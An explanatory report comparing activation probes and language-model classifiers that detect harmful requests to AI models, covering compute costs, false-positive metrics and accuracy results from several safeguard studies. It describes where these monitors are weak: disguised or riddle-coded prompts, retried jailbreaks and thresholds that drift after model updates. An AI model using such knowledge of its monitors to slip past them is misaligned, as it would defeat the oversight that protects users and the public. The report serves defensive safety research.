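# Cost and accuracy of activation probes and language-model classifiers for detecting harmful use of AI models

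## What is being compared, and how is a harm detector judged?

Companies such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI sell access to large language models, which generate text by predicting it one small piece at a time. A few users want help with building biological weapons or breaking into computer networks. Developers train their models to refuse these requests, but Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) judge in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that current training is not robust enough to rely on. People keep finding jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to answer requests it would normally refuse.

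The companies therefore run detectors alongside the model. An activation probe is a very small classifier whose input is numbers that the deployed model (the protected model) already computes while processing a conversation. A language-model classifier is a second language model that takes the text of the conversation and returns a judgement on it.

### What the detectors look for, and what a flag does

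Developers train or instruct each detector to block what is on a particular list, not harm in general. Anthropic trained one set of classifiers on requests and answers about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and aimed them at a narrow class of that material. The list for Claude Fable 5, a model Anthropic released in June 2026, is longer. On cybersecurity, Anthropic prohibits ransomware, malware and the sabotage of power or water systems. It also blocks penetration testing and the writing of exploits, because honest security testers and attackers make much the same requests. It allows some scanning of publicly accessible systems, and ordinary debugging and patching should always get through. Legitimate and harmful requests can also look alike in biology. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of captopril, a blood-pressure drug that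 scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom.

How much a mistake matters depends on what happens after a flag. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, a flagged request normally goes to a less capable model, which answers instead. If the user has turned off switching, the conversation pauses. The block can come before the answer starts or partway through it. Some flags have no effect that the user can see. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes cyber safeguards in which a probe screens all traffic. A flag from the probe only sends the conversation to a trained language model, whose result is combined with the probe's. Anthropic also runs more powerful classifiers offline to find jailbreak attempts.

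### From text to a probe's score

A language model cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, each of which updates every token's vector using the vectors of the tokens before it. After some layers, the vector for "payload" therefore differs between a question about rockets and a question about malware. These intermediate vectors are called activations. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, one of two open models in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* (2026), has 28 layers and computes 3,584 numbers per token at each layer, so a 100-token prompt produces about ten million numbers. The model uses these numbers to choose its next token, and a probe reuses some of them.

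A linear probe does this with one weighted sum:

p = σ(w·h + b)

Here h is the activation vector of one token at one layer, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a single number, the bias. The product w·h multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results. The sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), converts the total to a number between 0 and 1. A total of 0 becomes 0.5, 3 becomes 0.95, and −3 becomes 0.05. Such a probe for the Qwen model has 3,585 adjustable numbers, compared with roughly seven billion in the model itself.

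To train the probe, developers run labelled harmful and harmless texts through the protected model, store the activations, and adjust w and b until the scores match the labels as closely as possible, leaving the model itself unchanged. w is a direction in the space of activations, and the probe measures how far a text's activations lie along it. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) found a usable direction with almost no training, by subtracting the average activation of 100 harmless prompts from the average of 100 harmful ones.

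Researchers have not settled on which layer to use. Kramár and colleagues used a layer from the middle of the model. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, chose layer 31 of the 80 in Llama-3.3-70B by testing candidates on held-out data. In *Analysing Self-Harm Representations in Language Models* (2026), the best layers were 93–97% of the way through the network. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, joined the activations of every layer of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 into one vector, and their probe missed more attacks when it used fewer layers.

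The formula gives one score per token, and a conversation can have thousands of tokens. Pooling turns them into one verdict. A developer can average the activations over all tokens and score the average, score only the last token, or score every token and take the highest score. For a linear probe, averaging the activations before scoring gives the same result as averaging the raw scores, because the mean of w·h + b over the tokens equals w·(mean of h) + b. Taking the highest score is not equivalent, since one token can then decide the verdict.

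The choice of token also determines what the probe measures. *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* uses the last token of the prompt, so its probe reflects what the model has computed about the request before it writes anything. A detector that can stop an answer partway needs a score that updates as the model writes, and Cunningham, Wei and colleagues compute a score at each token and smooth it over the recent ones.

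### A second model that reads the text

A language-model classifier takes text as its input. Developers either fine-tune a model for the task or prompt an existing one, and Anthropic uses both methods.

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on labelled examples. McKenzie and colleagues replaced the final layer, which normally turns vectors into predictions of the next token, with a linear classification layer and retrained the whole model. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, kept the text-predicting layer and trained Anthropic models to complete a fixed passage after the user's text with either "harmful" or "not". Other Claude models wrote the roughly 70,000 training prompts according to a constitution, a document that sets out permitted and restricted content. Half asked for help with biological weapons and half were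 harmless. The team then disguised many of the prompts with ciphers, other languages and known jailbreak templates. They trained their probes on the same examples, so probes and fine-tuned classifiers both need labelled data.

Prompting a language model to classify text needs no training. Kramár and colleagues add the user's text to a fixed instruction, send both to a Gemini model and extract the verdict from its reply. They tried eight other instructions and saw no significant improvement. This method gives only a yes or no, with no score to adjust. McKenzie and colleagues obtained a graded score by comparing the probabilities that the model assigned to two possible continuations, one describing the text as high-stakes and the other as low-stakes. They did so partly because prompted models often refused to classify the text.

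A prompted classifier can apply a new policy as soon as someone edits the instruction, while a fine-tuned one needs new data and another training run. Anthropic did this when it revised its biology policy in August 2026.

Probes and language models can both judge a request alone or an answer in its context. An exchange classifier judges the answer together with the request. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues illustrate the need for one with a riddle. A user asks how to make "winter's breath" from "sun's fire" and "sea's gift", and the model replies in the same vocabulary with a way to make hydrochloric acid. A classifier that sees only the answer lacks the clues in the request that help decode it.

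### Counting the errors

Most of these detectors give each case a score and flag it if the score is above a threshold that the operator picks. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless cases that the detector flags. The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of harmful cases that it misses. Recall, also called the true positive rate, is one minus the FNR. With a lower threshold, the detector catches more harmful cases but also flags more harmless ones.

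Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" of requests that the company blocks even though it knows they are probably benign, so that it misses fewer harmful ones. Moving a threshold reduces one type of error but increases the other, so reducing both requires a better detector. Anthropic attempted this in its August update to the biology classifier. It rewrote the policy and retrained the classifier, which cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its tests, and it checked that the new version still generally flagged harmful and dual-use research content. However, part of the reduction came from changing what the classifier was meant to block, and Anthropic did not give recall figures for either version.

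To compare detectors without choosing a threshold, researchers plot recall against FPR at every threshold and measure the area under the curve (AUROC). This area equals the probability that the detector scores a random harmful case above a random harmless one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. Recall at a fixed FPR is a narrower measure, the share of harmful cases a detector catches when its threshold lets it flag, say, 1% of harmless ones.

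The two measures can lead to very different judgments of a detector when harm is rare. Suppose a service handles 1,000,000 exchanges, 100 of which are harmful, and its detector has 90% recall and an FPR of 0.1%.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | about 1,000 | about 998,900 | 999,900 |

Eleven of every twelve flags are wrong, even though both rates look excellent. Perfect recall would catch ten more harmful cases but leave the thousand false flags. Lowering the FPR to 0.01% would leave only about 100 false flags, and nearly half of all flags would then be right. At an FPR of 1%, which research papers often use when reporting results, there would be about 10,000 false flags for the same 90 harmful cases caught.

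Something similar has happened in practice. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic later had a prompted Claude Sonnet 5 check every human turn from the period when the filters were off. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's teams had produced 757 of them, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate tests of the safeguards. Staff read those 62, along with 30 of the test transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse, only a handful of conversations with a potential dual use. The review provides little information about recall because staff read only flagged transcripts.

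AUROC does not reflect this problem. *Analysing Self-Harm Representations in Language Models* uses it because it does not depend on a threshold or on the balance between the classes. That makes it useful for comparing a model's layers but less suitable for judging a live service, since it stays the same whether harm makes up half of the traffic or one exchange in ten thousand. AUROC also covers every FPR from 0 to 100%, and FPRs below 0.1% make up only a thousandth of that range. A detector that caught no harm at FPRs below 1% and all of it from 1% upwards would have an AUROC of 0.99 but would be useless at the threshold in the example.

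Measured cases are less extreme, but they also show that detectors with similar AUROCs can differ in recall at a low FPR. Across twelve small models, Llorente-Saguer compared the simple difference of averages with a direction refined by an optimiser. Their AUROCs were close, at 0.975 and 0.982, but their recall at 1% FPR was 71% and 80%. A publicly available safety classifier with nine billion parameters had an AUROC of 0.94 on the same test but caught only 30% of harmful prompts at 1% FPR.

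Very low error rates are hard to measure. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which describes Anthropic's first system of this kind, reports a rise of 0.38 percentage points in refusals on 5,000 real conversations, a difference of only 19 conversations. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues consider recall at a single FPR too noisy, so they use a log-space AUROC between 0.1% and 10% FPR, which gives the range from 0.1% to 1% the same weight as the range from 1% to 10%.

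An FPR also depends on which harmless cases it is measured on. Kramár and colleagues count false alarms separately on ordinary traffic and on "hard negatives", harmless prompts that resemble attacks. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues set several of their thresholds so that the classifier flags 0.1% of WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. That share approximates the FPR well as long as harm is very rare. In the example above, the detector flags 0.109% of all traffic, and its true FPR is 0.1%.

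The acceptable FPR depends on what happens when a conversation is flagged. At 1% FPR, McKenzie and colleagues' best probe caught 43% of high-stakes conversations and their best language model caught 55%. They conclude that neither could work alone where false alarms affect users directly. They consider even 20–40% FPR workable for a first filter whose flags only trigger a further check. High recall on single attempts may not be enough, because attackers retry. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance of getting past the detector, an attacker who tried ten times would have about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once.

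A probe costs much less to run than a language-model classifier because it reuses work that the protected model has already done. *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026) therefore counts only pooling and the final score as the cost of a probe, but counts a full extra pass through the classifier's own network as the cost of a text classifier. Anthropic's first classifiers, which were all separate language models, added 23.7% to the cost of running the protected model. A separate model can reason about the text without depending on what the protected model computed. Kramár and colleagues expect language models to cope better with text unlike the training data because they have a general ability to read text, while a probe has learned only the pattern in its training examples.

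## How much computation does each kind of detector add?

A simple way to estimate how much computation a detector uses is to count the additions and multiplications it performs for each token. For a probe, the count includes only the operations added to those the protected model already performs.

A linear probe computes a weighted sum, which takes one multiplication and one addition per activation. A layer of width d produces d activations per token, so a probe on one layer needs about 2d operations per token, and a probe on L layers needs about 2Ld. One layer of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct produces 3,584 activations per token, so a probe on it needs about 7,200 operations per token.

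A language-model classifier must compute its own activations. This takes about 2N operations per token for a classifier with N parameters, because each parameter is used in roughly one multiplication and one addition. A classifier with seven billion parameters therefore needs about 14 billion operations per token, about two million times as many as the probe. The difference is this large because each layer of a language model contains several matrices of roughly d by d weights, while the probe has only d weights.

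The 2N rule leaves out part of the work of attention, the step in which each token's vector takes in information from earlier tokens. McKenzie and colleagues include it, estimating S × (2N + 2mdS) operations for a text of S tokens and a Llama 3 model with m layers and token vectors of length d. The added attention work grows with the square of the text's length. For Llama-3.3-70B, it adds less than 4% at 4,000 tokens, the upper limit in their data, so they ignore it. By the same formula, it would equal the rest of the model's computation at about 107,000 tokens. A probe's computation grows only in proportion to the length, so its advantage on very long inputs is larger than an estimate based on 2N.

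### Working the published examples

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues compare a probe with a separate classifier, using Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, as their example. They list the model as having 46 layers of width 4,096, so a probe on all layers needs 2 × 46 × 4,096, or about 377,000, operations per token. A separate classifier the size of Gemma 3 4B would need about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many. McKenzie and colleagues list the same 27B model as having 62 layers of width 5,376. With those dimensions, the probe needs about 667,000 operations and the ratio drops to 12,000. The discrepancy hardly affects the conclusion, since either probe adds around 0.001% to the 54 billion operations per token that Gemma 3 27B already performs.

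How a probe pools its tokens also changes the count. *When Do Model Internals Help?* gives a formula for each type, written here for a text of n tokens and a probe on one layer of width d:

| Detector | Operations | Where they come from |
|---|---|---|
| Last-token probe | 2d | One weighted sum |
| Mean probe | nd + 2d | Adding up n vectors, then one weighted sum |
| Rolling probe | 2nd + 2n | A weighted sum at every token, then averages over 16-token windows, of which the highest counts |
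| Attention probe | 4nd + 5n | Two weighted sums at every token, one for its score and one for its importance, then a weighted average |
| Text classifier with N parameters | 2Nn | A full pass through a second model |

The paper reports that Qwen3Guard-Stream-4B, a ready-made safety classifier with four billion parameters, needs about 760,000 times as many operations as a rolling probe on Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. The formulas give a similar ratio, about 780,000. The classifier needs 8 billion operations per token, and the probe needs 2 × 5,120 + 2 = 10,242, where 5,120 is the width of the protected model. The difference of under 3% is unsurprising, because the published figure uses the average text length measured separately for each method, and "4B" is a rounded size.

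Attention probes look as if they should cost more than the table suggests when they follow an answer as the model writes it. Each new token changes the share that every earlier token has in the weighted average, which seems to call for a fresh calculation over the whole text. Kramár and colleagues show that a running update is enough. If a new token has importance s and score v, the old average A becomes

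A + β(v − A), with β = e^s / Z

where Z is the sum of e^s over all tokens so far, including the new one. The probe has to remember only A and Z (in practice the logarithm of Z, to avoid overflow), and it can discard each token's activations after using them. A probe with ten such averages, or "heads", keeps twenty numbers per conversation.

### Why published savings differ a hundredfold

Kramár and colleagues report that their probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as a language model. McKenzie and colleagues put the saving at around a million-fold. Much of the distance between such figures comes from the choice of what to compare, as the counts per token show:

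| Probe | Classifier | Probe operations | Classifier operations | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, all layers of Gemma 3 27B (46 layers assumed) | Gemma 3 4B | 377,000 | 8 billion | 21,000 |
| Rolling, one layer of Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3Guard-Stream-4B | 10,242 | 8 billion | 780,000 |
| Attention, one layer of Llama-3.3-70B | Llama-3.2-1B | 16,384 | 2 billion | 120,000 |
| Same | Llama-3.1-8B | 16,384 | 16 billion | 980,000 |
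| Same | Llama-3.3-70B, prompted | 16,384 | 140 billion | 8.5 million |

One classifier takes 120,000 times as much computation as an attention probe, and another, an eight-billion-parameter model, takes 8.5 million times as much as the same probe. The count for a single probe design can also vary: McKenzie and colleagues allow 2d operations per token for an attention probe, while *When Do Model Internals Help?* allows 4d.

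Google DeepMind's probe is also much larger than a linear one. Before pooling, it passes each token's activations through a small neural network with two layers of width 100. The first layer alone needs about 200d operations per token, a hundred times as many as a linear probe on the same activations. If a classifier needed a million times as much computation as a linear probe, it would need at most about ten thousand times as much as this one.

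The figures also use different units. Kramár and colleagues measure the language model's cost by the price of calling Gemini through its API, while the other papers count operations. A price reflects hardware, idle capacity and the seller's margin as well as arithmetic. It also covers the fixed instruction that a prompted classifier reads with every user's text, and that instruction can be longer than the text itself. Google does not publish Gemini's size, so outsiders cannot convert the price into operations.

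Whether a probe uses ten thousand or a million times less computation than a classifier makes almost no financial difference to an operator. If a 70-billion-parameter model serves a million exchanges of 1,000 tokens each, it performs about 1.4 × 10²⁰ operations. An eight-billion-parameter classifier that reads everything adds 11% to that, and a linear probe on one layer adds about 0.00001%. If the probe used a hundred times more computation, it would add about 0.001%, and replacing the classifier with it would still save almost all of the 11%. The saving depends on the classifier's size relative to the protected model.

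### Designs between a probe and a full classifier

Operators can also choose something in between. In their 2025 study, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues compared probes and separate classifiers with two designs that make the protected model do a little extra work. They expressed every cost as a share of the protected model's own compute:

| Detector | Added compute | Marked as illustrative |
|---|---|---|
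| Linear probe, using the average activation or smoothed token scores | 0.1% | Yes |
| Separate model, extra small | 0.6% | No |
| Separate model, small | 2% | No |
| Suffix probe | 3% | No |
| One retrained final layer | 4.25% | Yes |
| Separate model, medium | 9% | No |
| Separate model, large | 25% | No |

Anthropic describes all of these compute figures as heuristic. It says two of them, 0.1% and 4.25%, are only illustrative because the true values depend on confidential details of its models. The 0.1% for a linear probe looks much too high, since counting operations for a probe on one layer of Llama-3.3-70B gives a share more than 8,000 times smaller.

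A suffix probe adds a question to the end of the conversation before it reads the activations. Anthropic's suffix is roughly a hundred words long and contains a question about whether the dialogue includes information that enables biological harm, a warning about code words and disguises, and, at the end, the unfinished sentence "The dialog was". The probe reads the activations at the last token, which should contain the information the model needs to complete the sentence. The extra computation comes from running the protected model on the suffix. Because the suffix has a fixed length, it adds proportionally more to short prompts. If it were 120 tokens long, it would add 3% to a 4,000-token prompt and 60% to a 200-token one.

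The added computation depends on where the question is placed. Text added at the end leaves the earlier activations valid, because they depend only on the tokens before it. An instruction at the beginning changes all the activations after it, so the model has to process the whole conversation again. McKenzie and colleagues therefore count a complete second pass for their prompted Llama-3.3-70B, even though it is also the model being protected. They note that asking the question at the end might take less computation, but that the effect on performance is unclear. Anthropic also tested a version of this without a probe, adding the same suffix and measuring the probability the model assigned to the dialogue being harmful.

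The other intermediate design is a partly retrained model. Developers copy the protected model's final layer and train the copy to classify. The classifier shares all the earlier layers with the protected model, and the original final layer still produces the answers. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues prefer this to training the protected model itself as a classifier, which could impair its other abilities, make the safeguard harder to patch and complicate an already complex training process.

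The retrained layer has to process the entire conversation, and the design also uses the suffix. The added 4.25% would fit 3% for the suffix plus 1.25% for one layer out of 80, though the real number of layers is confidential. If there are 80 layers, retraining 16 would add about 23%, nearly as much as the large separate model. The team tried retraining 2, 4, 8 and 16 layers and found no clear benefit over one. In their tests, the single retrained layer performed about as well as the large separate model, and the better probes performed between the small and medium separate models.

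The computation added by a separate classifier also depends on which model reads which part of the conversation. Anthropic's earlier system used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to read requests and a smaller model to read answers. When Cunningham, Wei and colleagues replaced both with one exchange classifier based on Haiku 3.5, the larger model had to read the answers too, and the safeguard's compute rose by 50%.

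A classifier that checks an answer repeatedly while the protected model writes it needs prompt caching, which stores the classifier's intermediate results between checks. Without caching, the classifier would reprocess the prompt and the answer so far at every check. For a 1,000-token prompt and a 1,000-token answer checked every 100 tokens, it would process 15,500 tokens instead of 2,000.

### What the operation counts leave out

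The counts for probes leave out the work of getting activations to the probe. The protected model already computes the activations, but serving software normally discards them once the next layer has used them, so someone has to build a way to pass them to the probe. At two bytes per number, one layer of Llama-3.3-70B produces 16 kilobytes of activations per token, and all 80 layers produce 1.3 megabytes. A 1,000-token exchange would require moving 16 megabytes for one layer or 1.3 gigabytes for all 80.

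A linear probe can avoid most of this traffic. Its weighted sum over all layers is the sum of one weighted sum per layer, so the hardware that runs a layer can compute that layer's part and pass on a single number. Probes that first pass the activations of several layers through a joint network cannot split the work so easily. A linear probe also needs very little memory between tokens. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues average the scores over a 16-token window in training but use an exponential moving average in deployment, which gives recent tokens more weight and requires storing only one number instead of a buffer of recent scores.

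Handling activations becomes a burden during training, because developers go through the same examples many times. Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind recommend saving the activations to disk once, so that a team can try many probe designs without running the protected model again. This suits probes that read one layer. For probes that read all layers, storage and loading time grow with the number of layers, which they give as the reason Anthropic prefers to recompute activations during training.

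Storage is cheap for short texts and a single layer. McKenzie and colleagues kept 414 gigabytes of datasets and saved activations for less than $10 a month. Computing the activations required a machine with two H100 graphics processors and about 400 gigabytes of memory. Training a probe then took up to two hours on one older A100, and fine-tuning the eight-billion-parameter Llama classifier took about two hours on one H100. The two kinds of detector therefore took similar time to train, at least at this scale, despite the enormous difference in the computation needed to run them. Computing for the whole project cost about $7,000, including failed experiments and debugging, which cost the most for the fine-tuned classifiers.

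Training a probe can take much less computation than this. In *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) calibrated a probe using ten pairs of texts, each with one text that followed a written rule and one that broke it. This took twenty passes through the monitored model and a subtraction of averages, with no optimisation. The full procedure also used further labelled examples to choose the layer and the threshold. Recalibrating such a probe when the monitored model changes takes little computation.

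Training probes on long inputs, however, is expensive. For a model as wide as Llama-3.3-70B, one layer's activations for a million-token prompt take up 16 gigabytes. Kramár and colleagues had training examples of up to a million tokens, and the full set did not fit into the memory of their accelerators, even on large clusters. They had to swap data in and out continually, and training cost 22 times as much as on short texts. A custom loading system made their use of the hardware about five times more efficient, but they still looked for probe designs that could learn from short texts alone. Training many variants multiplies the expense. Google DeepMind trained each probe in its main comparison from 100 random starting points and kept the one with the lowest validation error, and its automated search tested about 2,500 designs.

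These are mostly one-off costs, which a large service can spread over billions of exchanges. For a small service, a ready-made classifier may cost less overall, even though it needs several hundred thousand times as many operations per token as a probe.

### If language models keep getting cheaper

When language models get cheaper, a probe saves less money, because running the probe already costs almost nothing. Suppose an operator spends $10 million a year on a language-model classifier. Replacing it with a probe would save nearly $10 million a year. If the price of an equally accurate classifier fell tenfold, the probe would save only nearly $1 million a year, but the engineers who extract activations and retrain the probe for each new model would cost as much as before.

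Cunningham, Wei and colleagues cut the compute for one of Anthropic's classifiers to about a third of its previous level by moving it from Claude Haiku 3.5 to Haiku 4.5 and improving the software that runs it. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues warn that their comparison may underrate small classifiers, because they trained each model on an amount of data proportional to its size. More data or distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's outputs, might make small separate models the better choice.

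However, the protected model usually gets cheaper too. If both prices fall at the same rate, a classifier that added 25% to the cost of an answer still adds 25%, and a company competing on price has as much reason as before to remove it. The classifier's share shrinks only if small models improve faster than large ones, or if the company serves a larger model with the same classifier. The total bill also depends on traffic. If lower prices bring in ten times as many requests, the operator in the example again pays $10 million for the classifier.

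## How accurate are probes beside language-model classifiers on the same data?

A fair comparison gives a probe and a language-model classifier the same training examples and the same test cases, and sets both to flag the same share of harmless text. Few studies meet all these conditions, but four come close. In each study's main comparison, the best language model was more accurate than the best probe, though the studies differ in how large the language model had to be to beat the probe.

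### Separate classifiers of four sizes

Cunningham, Peng and colleagues made the most systematic comparison, testing how well each method detects requests for help with biological weapons. They trained probes on the largest model in the Claude 3 Sonnet family, and separate classifiers on smaller models in the same family that need about 0.6%, 2%, 9% and 25% as much compute. They trained every detector on the same 70,000 or so synthetic prompts and gave it only the user's prompt to classify, without the model's answer.

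The test prompts deliberately differed from the training data. About 4,000 of the harmful ones were disguised questions about dangerous biology, and the team had kept some of the disguises out of training. Another 2,500 came from red-teamers, people who attack a system to test it. An earlier classifier had judged that each of these drew a harmful answer from a Claude model. The harmless prompts included OR-Bench, a set with many innocent requests that sound dangerous, so the team expected more false alarms than on ordinary traffic.

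The team scored the detectors by log-space AUROC, which counts only FPRs from 0.1% to 10% and gives equal ratios the same weight. Scaled to run from 0 to 1, it is

(1 / ln 100) × ∫ recall(f) / f df, from f = 0.001 to f = 0.1

where recall(f) is the detector's recall at an FPR of f, and ln 100 is the width of the range on a logarithmic scale. A detector that catches harm only at FPRs of 1% and above can have an ordinary AUROC of 0.99, but its log-space AUROC is at most 0.5. Random guessing scores about 0.02.

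Two probes scored about the same, between the 2% and the 9% classifier. One was the suffix probe, with its added question. The other was the exponential-moving-average (EMA) probe, which scores every token and updates a running average:

averageₜ = 0.5 × scoreₜ + 0.5 × averageₜ₋₁

The highest value that the average reaches is the probe's verdict.

A third probe, which averages the activations over the whole prompt, did worse than even the 0.6% classifier. The team trained it exactly as they trained the EMA probe, and the two differ only in how they combine the tokens at test time. A 20-token dangerous passage in a 2,000-token prompt makes up 1% of the average, but it can determine the maximum on its own.

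The design with one retrained final layer scored about the same as the 25% classifier. On held-out data resembling the training set, it had a clearly higher error than separate classifiers that matched it on the real test. The team suspects that the larger underlying model helps it generalise to unfamiliar prompts. If so, a test on familiar data would understate the accuracy of detectors that reuse a large model's computation.

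The study's main weakness is that nobody attacked these detectors directly. The red-teamers were attacking Claude 3.5 models protected by other defences, and did not know about the probes. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues warn that probes could do relatively worse under direct attack, partly because they are built into the model the attacker is trying to manipulate.

### High-stakes conversations from unfamiliar sources

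McKenzie and colleagues tested how well detectors identify high-stakes interactions rather than misuse. They call an interaction high-stakes if its context indicates that the model's actions or answers could have substantial real-world consequences. A patient who asks a chatbot about chest pain is in a high-stakes conversation but is not misusing the model. The recall figures are therefore weak evidence of how many weapons requests a probe would catch, although the ranking of the detectors is still informative.

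The team used the same synthetic conversations, written by OpenAI's GPT-4o, to train probes on Llama-3.3-70B and to fine-tune smaller Llama and Gemma models. They also tested several models with prompting alone. The test set had 6,461 conversations from six outside collections, including medical records, tool-use logs and red-teaming prompts, split equally between high-stakes and low-stakes cases. GPT-4o labelled these too, and the team discarded any case with an uncertain label or a stakes rating between 4 and 7 out of 10. That removed many of the borderline cases, which probably made the test easier for every detector.

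The best probes reached a mean AUROC above 0.91, higher than that of the models with one billion parameters, both versions of Gemma-3-12B and a prompted Llama-3.1-8B. The fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and the prompted models with 27 and 70 billion parameters tended to do best.

At a 1% FPR the prompted Llama-3.1-8B overtook the probes, and the best language model led the best probe by 55% recall to 43%.

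The result for Gemma-3-12B deserves less weight than the model's size suggests. After fine-tuning, it generalised worse than the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, and McKenzie and colleagues say they may not have tuned its training settings well enough. Results for the fine-tuned models also varied considerably between random seeds.

The probes improved much more once they had examples from the setting where they would be used. The team first trained a probe on synthetic conversations, then on a few labelled ones from the same collections as the test. Thirty-two of these examples, half of them high-stakes, clearly improved the probe. With more, it outperformed the prompted Llama-3.3-70B, the strongest language model in the comparison. The synthetic data remained useful even when the team had 256 real examples to add.

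However, the team did not give the fine-tuned language models the same extra examples, so nobody knows which kind of detector would have gained more from them. This is the most important gap in the study, because an operator with labelled conversations from its own service can use them to train either kind.

### Recorded attacks on Claude

In January 2026 Anthropic published a comparison much closer to its live systems. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues trained a probe on the activations of all layers of Claude Sonnet 4 and compared it with two fine-tuned exchange classifiers, one built on Claude Haiku 4.5 and the other on an internal model about a third the size of Haiku. They set each detector's threshold so that it flagged 0.1% of the WildChat conversations.

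The test used about 7,000 exchanges in which red-teamers sought help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. None of these red-teamers had contributed to the classifiers' training data. Language models graded each complete answer for harm against a rubric, and an attack counted as blocked if the detector flagged the exchange at any point. About 1.4% of attacks succeeded against the probe, fewer than against the smaller classifier and slightly more than against the classifier built on Haiku 4.5.

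The probe needed a special training method to do this well. Each training label covers a whole exchange, but the probe scores every token, and a harmful exchange usually opens with harmless text. Ordinary training would push the probe to score that opening as harmful. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues therefore weight the training error at each position by e^z, where z is the 16-token average of the raw scores. A position with an average of 3 counts about 400 times as much as one with −3. The harmless opening has almost no influence on training, while training heavily penalizes a confident false alarm in a harmless exchange. Probes trained without the averaging and the weighting missed the most attacks.

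The probe was trained on about a quarter of the available exchanges, and training on more did not help. Its training labels came from another language-model classifier, fine-tuned from Claude Sonnet 4, though labels taken directly from the synthetic data worked about as well.

The probe nearly matched Haiku 4.5 when all three detectors flagged the same share of harmless WildChat traffic, but it flagged more harmless scientific requests. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues do not say how many more. If they had instead set the detectors to flag the same share of questions from chemists and biologists, the probe would have needed a higher threshold and would have missed more attacks. Scientists are the users most likely to be affected by false alarms from a safeguard against biological and chemical weapons.

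The attacks were also recordings, so attackers could not adapt to the probe. The probe's false negative rate may be higher than 1.4%, because that figure is a share of all 7,000 attempts, including any that produced nothing harmful.

### What an AUROC of 0.98 conceals

*When Do Model Internals Help?*, from Peking University, compares four probes on Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct with two text classifiers. One classifier was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, fine-tuned on the same 20,000 labelled answers used to train the probes. The other was the ready-made Qwen3Guard-Stream-4B. The test used 829 complete answers (346 harmful and 483 safe) that Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct had written under two known jailbreaks.

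The team chose thresholds on a separate set of answers, aiming for an FPR of 1% or 5%, and then measured the FPR that each detector actually had on the test:

| Detector | AUROC | Recall / actual FPR, aiming for 1% | Recall / actual FPR, aiming for 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean probe | 0.982 | 89.6% / 3.9% | 98.6% / 19.0% |
| Last-token probe | 0.972 | 73.7% / 2.5% | 95.4% / 10.4% |
| Rolling probe | 0.971 | 92.8% / 6.8% | 96.2% / 12.2% |
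| Attention probe | 0.965 | 85.5% / 3.9% | 96.8% / 14.5% |
| Fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B | 0.995 | 92.8% / 0.2% | 98.3% / 6.2% |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream-4B | 0.996 | 95.1% / 2.1% | 96.8% / 5.6% |

The best probe's AUROC is only 0.014 below Qwen3Guard's. However, at the 5% setting the mean probe caught six more harmful answers than Qwen3Guard (341 versus 335) and flagged 65 more safe ones (92 versus 27).

The rolling probe and the fine-tuned classifier are even easier to compare at the 1% setting, where each caught 321 harmful answers. The probe also flagged 33 safe answers, while the classifier flagged one. Both were trained on the same examples, so better training data cannot explain the difference.

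The weak point of these figures is that the team set the threshold with only 51 safe answers. Each answer represents about 2 percentage points, so the sample was too small for a 1% target. With the same 51 answers, the two text classifiers came within about a percentage point of the 5% target, while the probes ended up at 10% to 19%. A larger calibration set would show how much of the probes' overshoot was due to chance.

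Even a well-chosen threshold may stop working when an operator updates the protected model. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) examines updates where the operator keeps the old probe and threshold. The probe's false-positive rate (FPR) shifted while its AUROC barely changed, and a check based on AUROC missed most of the failures. Resetting the threshold on harmless prompts brought the average FPR back to between 0.96 and 1.02 times its target.

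The ranking of the probes also depended on which model wrote the answers. The Peking University team ran answers from the much smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B through the 32-billion-parameter model. The mean probe had looked best on the larger model's own answers, but here it did worse than the rolling probe and both classifiers, and its AUROC fell from 0.982 to 0.844. The rolling probe's AUROC fell only to 0.962, close to the fine-tuned classifier's 0.968. At the 5% setting, the rolling probe and the fine-tuned classifier both had an actual FPR of 6.7%, and the probe caught 84.7% of harmful answers while the classifier caught 86.2%. Qwen3Guard caught 92.9%, but with an FPR of 9.8%.

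### Newer guard models and larger probes

Several companies and research groups release guard models, which are language models trained specifically to judge safety. Comparing a probe with a guard model is convenient, but the two have rarely been trained on the same data.

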